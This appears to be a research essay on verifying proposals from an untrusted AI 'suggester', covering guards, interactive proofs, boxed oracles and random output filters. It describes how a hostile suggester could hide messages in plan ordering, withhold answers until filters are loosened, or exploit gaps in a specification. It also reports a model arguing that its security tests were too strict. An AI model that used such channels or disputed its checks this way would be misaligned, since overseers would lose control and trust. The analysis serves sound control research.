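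A guard can also help with expected utility. Suppose nobody can prove that B is acceptable, but the agent can start B and go back to holding at any time without losing anything. If a guard makes the agent go back before the result could fall below 0.40, guarded B is provably at least as good as holding. The guard might sometimes interrupt B unnecessarily and reduce its value from 0.90 to 0.85, which is still much better than 0.55.

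Guards need a check that works in advance and a safe way to stop. No check on a message can establish how a million readers will react to it, and an aircraft can't stop in the middle of a landing. For proposals like these, demanding proof can give up much of the search component's power, even if the suggester designs them to be provable.

Moser and colleagues say that their worst-case theorems don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings, and Franco and Gershenson say that people may still be able to build safe agents despite theirs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from his in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that a verifier can in principle check one fixed, finite system at one moment, but argues that a system can have an automatic guarantee of staying safe only if its behaviour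 has stopped changing, which means it is no longer general.

That conclusion is too strong. His argument shows that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. But a designer only needs to show that the property survives in one system built for the purpose. For example, if a fixed gate blocks every attempt to write outside a folder, and the suggester cannot bypass the gate, the files outside the folder remain safe however the suggester changes.

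Nobody has measured how much performance real agents would lose if they had to design everything to be provable. The packet filters with proofs were faster than the alternatives, but they were tiny, handwritten programs. EasyProver left almost half of its statements about puzzle programs unproved. Those programs weren't written to be easy to verify, so the result is a poor guide to what a suggester could achieve if it wrote the program and the proof together.

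### Asking for more than the minimum

The original rule lets the agent settle for A even if the suggester could have proved something better. The agent can avoid this by working down a list of thresholds. It first asks for a proof that some action is worth at least 0.9, then 0.8, then 0.7, and takes the first action that passes. Suppose the suggester can prove that B is worth at least 0.7, although B's true value is 0.90. The first two searches fail, the third finds B, and the agent gets 0.90 instead of 0.55.

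The agent must still compare the action with its fallback, because an action that is provably worth at least 0.3 could be worse than holding. The failed searches also take time. If the agent has ten seconds and divides them equally among five thresholds, it will miss a proof for B that takes three seconds to find.

The agent can avoid some of this waste by working upwards. Once the suggester has proved that A is at least as good as holding, the agent can make A its new default and require the next proposal to be at least as good as A. At the deadline it carries out the latest default, which can't be worse than holding if the theory is sound. This suits an agent that doesn't know how long its proofs will take.

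Neither method removes the Löbian obstacle. Searching in the wrong order can even stop one agent from relying on the next, as in the earlier chain of agents.

### Interactive proofs

So far, the suggester has had to supply a complete written proof. In an interactive proof, the verifier instead sends questions, often chosen at random, to a powerful but untrusted program called the prover, and checks the answers to establish that a claim is almost certainly true. In this design, the suggester would be the prover.

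A weak verifier can check much more if it can ask the prover questions. According to a theorem from 1992, a single prover can then convince a fast verifier of the right answer to any PSPACE problem. These problems include the safety problem for agents with limited memory, where short written proofs probably don't always exist. But the prover may need an impractical amount of computing time, so researchers look for "doubly efficient" proofs, in which the prover's work is manageable and the verifier's is much smaller.

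*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends such proofs to calculations that consult an outside source, such as a database or a person's judgement. Earlier work had two competing AI models argue before a judge. That approach assumes the models are equally capable and one of them is truthful, while the new method needs only one model, which may be dishonest.

Suppose a calculation combines 10,000 human judgements into one verdict, and the verdict would stay the same if any 1% of the judgements changed. Chen and colleagues call such a calculation robust. One of their methods then works roughly like this:

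1. The prover carries out the whole calculation, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the list. After that, it cannot change the list without being caught.
2. In a short exchange, the prover shows that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed verdict.
3. The verifier picks 200 entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the person to see whether the answers match.

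If more than 100 of the recorded answers are false, the chance that the verifier picks none of them is about 13%. If it picked 1,400 entries, the chance would be less than one in a million. If 100 or fewer are false, they don't matter, because the verdict is robust to that many errors.

Safety requirements are often not robust. If a plan is acceptable only when all 10,000 steps are safe, one false answer can change the verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority, but with three judgements for each step, a dishonest prover still needs to falsify only two of the 30,000 answers. The method therefore seems better suited to judging the overall quality of a plan than to ruling out a single fatal step. They also cite a proof that no such method can work for every calculation that consults an outside source, because the result sometimes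 depends on every answer.

The other main method needs only one question to the outside source, if a polynomial of limited degree gives the source's answers. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1,000,000 can agree at no more than 1,000,000 points, so if the verifier picks one point at random from 2^128 possibilities, the chance that a false polynomial matches the true one at that point is less than one in 10^32. An ordinary database can be rewritten as a polynomial, but then a trusted source must supply the polynomial's value at the random point, which may mean reading the whole database.

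The methods that use the fewest questions assume that the prover can't break the cryptography behind the fingerprint, which is a serious assumption when the suggester may be more capable than its designers. Chen and colleagues also give methods that work against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the verifier has to do more work. They haven't tested any of their methods in practice, and all of the methods require the verifier to have an exact description of the calculation.

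Interactive proofs would help a suggester-verifier agent most when the evidence for a proposal is a long calculation, such as a simulation with a billion steps. A written proof might have to record every step. An interactive verifier could confirm the result with far less work, but the agent would have to accept a small chance of error at each decision. If the suggester has no calculation that would settle whether its proposal is acceptable, questioning it won't produce one, and the agent still has to take its fallback action.

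## How far can an untrusted suggester steer outcomes through proposals that pass?

A verifier limits which proposals can pass, but the suggester still chooses among those that do. If the definition of expected utility is right, the most a hostile suggester can do with that choice is make the agent miss better options, because no passing action is worth less than the fallback. If the definition has errors, or the agent checks only a narrow safety property, the choice can be enough to do serious harm, even if the suggester affects the world only through what it returns.

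### Counting the choices

We can measure the suggester's freedom in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of proposals that would pass. The suggester has 10 bits of freedom if 1,024 proposals would pass, and none if only one would.

The number of acceptable proposals grows quickly. A plan with ten steps that can go in any order has 3,628,800 possible orders, so the choice of order can carry about 21.8 bits. There are only 456,976 strings of four letters, so the order could convey any four-letter word to somebody who knew the code.

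The suggester can also return nothing, so even if only one action could pass, it would still choose between that action and the fallback. If the agent makes a decision every half second, the suggester gets 7,200 such choices an hour, enough to encode 900 characters of text.

Bits count options, not their importance. Choosing between two colours of paint and choosing between two drugs both take one bit.

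### When the definition of utility is right

In the earlier example with four actions, holding was worth 0.40, A 0.55, B 0.90 and C 0.20. A hostile suggester that could prove both A and B acceptable would propose A or nothing. It could leave the agent up to 0.50 worse off than B would, but it could never get C accepted. This holds only if the definition covers everything that matters, including the effects of any message hidden in the plan.

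*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, by Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), examines how much people lose when they leave a search to someone with different preferences. They can limit the loss by announcing a minimum value and accepting any proposal that meets it. Suppose a suggester finds ten actions, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The best of the ten is worth 0.91 on average. With a minimum of 0.8, at least one action qualifies 89% of the time, so the agent gets at least 0.8 × 0.89 = 0.71 on average, even if the suggester always proposes the worst action that qualifies. With a minimum of 0.4, the guaranteed average is only 0.40.

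Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that a suitable minimum guarantees a constant fraction of the best available value under much more general conditions. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, prove similar results for many problems that limit which options the searcher may investigate. The reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) includes a later extension to proposals that bundle several options.

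These guarantees assume that the suggester would rather have a proposal accepted than have none accepted. A suggester that prefers the fallback can withhold every proposal, and the agent then gets 0.40 whatever the minimum is. The guarantees also assume that the suggester can prove that an action reaches the minimum.

### When the definition has errors or gaps

Suppose the suggester can choose from 1,000 plans. Twenty are better than the fallback and pass. Ten are harmful but pass because the definition overrates them. The other 970 fail. A plan drawn at random from all 1,000 has a 1% chance of being one of the overrated ten, but a plan drawn at random from the thirty that pass has a 33% chance.

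Strong search makes this worse. If the ten overrated plans have the highest scores, an honest suggester that examines all 1,000 plans and proposes the one with the highest score will always propose an overrated plan. A weaker suggester that examines only 50 plans, chosen at random, would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

A narrow safety property leaves the suggester even more room. Suppose an agent has to prove only that it writes no files outside its folder, and its task is to write a report of 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 64 symbols. There are 2^12,000 possible reports, and all of them satisfy the property, whether they are useful, useless or skilfully fraudulent. The suggester therefore has 12,000 bits of freedom.

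Such gaps matter even when the suggester has no bad intentions. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), security experts audited 20 failed attempts by each of six language models. One model, Kimi-K3, treated the list of required functions as complete. Its programs implemented those functions but lacked defences against attack. When its own tests revealed a security problem, it argued that the tests were too strict.

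### An oracle that says only yes or no

In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky gives the suggester almost no freedom. An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions, and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is ZFC without the axiom of choice. He presents the idea as a conversation where Alice proposes tighter and tighter restrictions and Bob finds fault with each.

Alice first proposes keeping an AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. She then limits the answers to a few bits and suggests asking which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob replies that nobody could trust the answer, because a hostile AI could pick the policy that helps a later hostile AI.

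In Alice's last version, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI sends a proof to a verifier. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, and thermite then destroys the verifier so nobody ever sees the proof. If ZF is sound and the verifier works, the AI can't get a 1 for a false theorem, so it can only influence the output by withholding a proof of a true one.

Bob agrees that this "might actually work" but calls it useless. He says MIRI researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need, and most of their work is thinking up theorems. Such an oracle would advance some fields of mathematics by decades, but MIRI's by perhaps a month. It would be more useful if it could also suggest the theorems, but then it would again have many possible outputs to choose from, and a way to influence how people design AI.

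In his closing notes on Arbital, Yudkowsky recommends spelling out how a restricted AI would be used to save the world, because the details often show that the plan is either unsafe or not very useful. This is good advice, but a restricted AI can still be useful for more modest aims. If people have written a program and want to know that it never writes outside its folder, they only need a single bit that is 1 if this has been proved. The bit is of little use if they don't have a program yet, because they can learn that a suitable program provably exists without learning how to write it. An agent that allowed its suggester only this one bit would need someone else to come up with its actions.

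### From yes or no to a whole answer

Yes-or-no questions can still recover a complete answer if a computer can check it. Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010) describes how to do this with an AI that wants to destroy civilisation. The AI works only on problems whose solutions a computer can check, and a filter sits between it and the outside world. The filter reports only whether the AI has supplied a solution, and does so at a fixed time so that the AI cannot send a message by answering early or late.

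Suppose the answers are strings of four digits, and 0110, 1010 and 1011 are acceptable. The questions then go like this:

1. Is there an acceptable answer that starts with 0? Yes.
2. With 00? No, so the answer starts with 01.
3. With 010? No, so it starts with 011.
4. With 0110? Yes.

For each "yes", the AI has to show the filter an acceptable answer, but the people outside see only the word "yes". They end up with 0110, the first acceptable answer in numerical order. The AI knew two others but could not influence which one they received.

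The procedure is weak because a "no" shows only that the AI didn't supply an answer. If the AI withholds 0110 at the first question, the procedure leads to 1010 instead. Christiano proposed using a fresh AI for each question, rewarding those that produced a solution and destroying those that didn't. In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that the separate AIs might predict one another's choices and cooperate without communicating. Christiano defended the scheme at first but later wrote that it doesn't work. The scheme also suited an untrusted suggester poorly, because its safety depended on the AIs' goals.

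### Demanding one particular answer

A verifier can avoid relying on rewards by requiring a proof that the proposal is the canonical answer, the only one that a fixed rule selects. This sometimes takes little computation. For example, if we ask for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8051, with the smaller one first, "83 and 97" is the only answer. The verifier only needs to check the multiplication, the order and that both numbers are prime.

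The proof usually has to rule out every earlier candidate. Christiano thought a hundred clever people might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, in a hundred years, but he doubted they could also prove they had found its shortest proof.

Interactive proofs help with some problems. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser and Grossman, 2017) studies exchanges in which even a malicious prover can't get the verifier to accept anything but the canonical answer, except with a small probability. For example, there may be many ways to match the points of two networks that are identical apart from their labels, and the canonical match could be the first in alphabetical order. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) also requires checking an answer to take much less time than finding it. Its protocols are for problems that computers can already solve in a reasonable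 time, which leaves out most open-ended planning.

A canonical answer can also be a bad one. As *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* points out, if almost every cure for cancer that meets the stated conditions also wiped out humanity, the procedure would probably return one of those. The rule could instead select the action with the highest expected utility, but the suggester would then have to prove that its proposal is the best, and any errors in the definition would matter even more. Under any rule, the suggester can still withhold the answer.

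### Keeping a random part of the acceptable outputs

Christiano also described a faster procedure that adds random constraints until only one solution is left. It needs about 80 questions to extract a proof of length one trillion. Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, instead uses random constraints that leave many acceptable outputs but make it unlikely that any of them is dangerous.

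The designers randomly choose a rule that gives every possible output a number from 0 to m − 1, and accept only outputs numbered 0. The rule can be a short formula with a few randomly chosen values, so they don't need to list the outputs. They tell the suggester the rule, and anyone can check whether an output is numbered 0.

Suppose there are 2^40 acceptable outputs, about a trillion, and 2^10 = 1,024 of them are dangerous. With m = 2^25, the rule keeps one output in about 34 million:

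- It should leave about 2^40 / 2^25 = 2^15 acceptable outputs, or 32,768.
- Each dangerous output survives with probability 1 in 2^25. Adding up these probabilities for all 1,024 gives 2^10 / 2^25 = 1 in 2^15, so the chance that any survives is at most about 1 in 33,000.
- The chance that no acceptable output survives is also below 1 in 2^15, by a standard inequality that Fischer applies to the number of survivors.

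The filter reduces the suggester's freedom from 40 bits to about 15. The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the suggester is, because no suggester can choose a dangerous output if the filter has removed them all.

The guarantee covers a single draw of the rule. If an agent drew a new rule for each decision, with the same numbers every time, the chance that at least one dangerous output survived would be about 63% over 33,000 decisions. At two decisions a second, that many decisions would take about four and a half hours.

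The filter also makes the search harder. If the suggester finds acceptable outputs one at a time and can't aim for those numbered 0, it will need to find about 34 million before one passes. The designers can reduce this work by basing the number on the action alone, so that the suggester can discard most actions before looking for proofs.

Choosing m is the hardest part, because nobody knows how many outputs are acceptable or dangerous. If m is too large, the rule may exclude every acceptable output. The designers might then try again with a smaller m, but Fischer warns that the suggester could withhold acceptable outputs until they have relaxed the rule enough for a dangerous one to pass.

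If m is about as large as the number of acceptable outputs, roughly one of them survives, so the agent in effect picks an acceptable output at random. *How to safely use an optimizer* compares this to a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of taking the best one.

### Are dangerous outputs rare?

Fischer assumes that an output is dangerous only if somebody has carefully optimised it for a harmful goal, and that such outputs are rare. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* objects that computer systems are normally insecure. A plan for finding a cancer cure might involve storing data in a database but omit the step of changing the default password. Strangers could then copy everything, including the AI, even though no step of the plan was malicious.

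If this is right, a random filter may achieve nothing, because on average it leaves the share of dangerous outputs unchanged. It protects the agent only if it removes so many outputs that probably no dangerous one is left. With 2^40 acceptable outputs and m = 2^25, the result depends on how many are dangerous:

| Dangerous outputs | Share of acceptable outputs | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | about 1 in a billion | at most a 1 in 33,000 chance that any survives |
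| 2^20 | about 1 in a million | at most a 1 in 32 chance that any survives |
| 2^30 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 32 survive |
| 2^39 | half | about 16,000 survive |

We can test the objection on programs written by language models, where "acceptable" means a program works and "dangerous" means an attacker can exploit it. *BaxBench* (2025) tests models on writing server-side code for web applications. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of such research, reports that attacks succeeded on around half of the correct *BaxBench* programs. It also describes a test of coding agents in which most working solutions were insecure, even when the prompts included hints about vulnerabilities. According to *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), 29.2% of the working samples from four open models failed a security check.

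These shares belong near the bottom of the table, so the objection holds for ordinary security flaws. The programs came from particular models and aren't a random sample of all working programs, but the true share of insecure programs would have to be many thousands of times smaller for this filter to help. The results don't refute Fischer's claim about outputs an AI has designed for a hidden purpose, and such outputs may well be rare. He replied that security against people and accidents is a different and easier problem. It may be, but the filter doesn't solve it, and a hostile suggester doesn't need an elaborate design if half of ordinary working programs are insecure.

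The commenter also argued that even one bit of choice could be enough, if the AI used it to pick the less secure of two common databases. A reply pointed out that the AI can't choose which bit it controls. If two outputs survive the filter, the AI can only choose between those two, and they may not differ in any important way. Both are partly right. If half of all acceptable outputs are insecure and two survive, there is a 75% chance that at least one is insecure, so the AI can raise the risk from 50% to 75%. If ten survive, it can raise the risk to 99.9%.

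### Tightening the specification

Designers can also add the missing requirement to the specification. If half the acceptable programs are insecure, a complete security requirement would remove exactly that half. The suggester would lose only one bit of freedom, whereas the random filter takes away 25 bits and still leaves half of the remaining programs insecure.

But somebody has to know what to add. The most detailed prompts in *BaxBench* relied on knowing a program's likely weaknesses in advance, which is often impossible in practice. For some tasks, though, such as writing a forum, a reminder about security was enough to move models from writing mostly insecure programs to writing almost only secure ones.

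Requiring security can also make the task harder. In *BaxBench*, security instructions led to more programs that were both correct and secure, but generally fewer correct programs overall. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* found a similar trade-off when models received information about relevant weaknesses. One program was supposed to accept a list of a user's preferred languages. The more secure version blocked the characters an attacker could use, but accepted only one language.

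These experiments used prompts and tests, whereas a suggester would also have to prove each added requirement. The designers still have to require the program to do its job because, as *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) notes, a program that does nothing avoids every security weakness.
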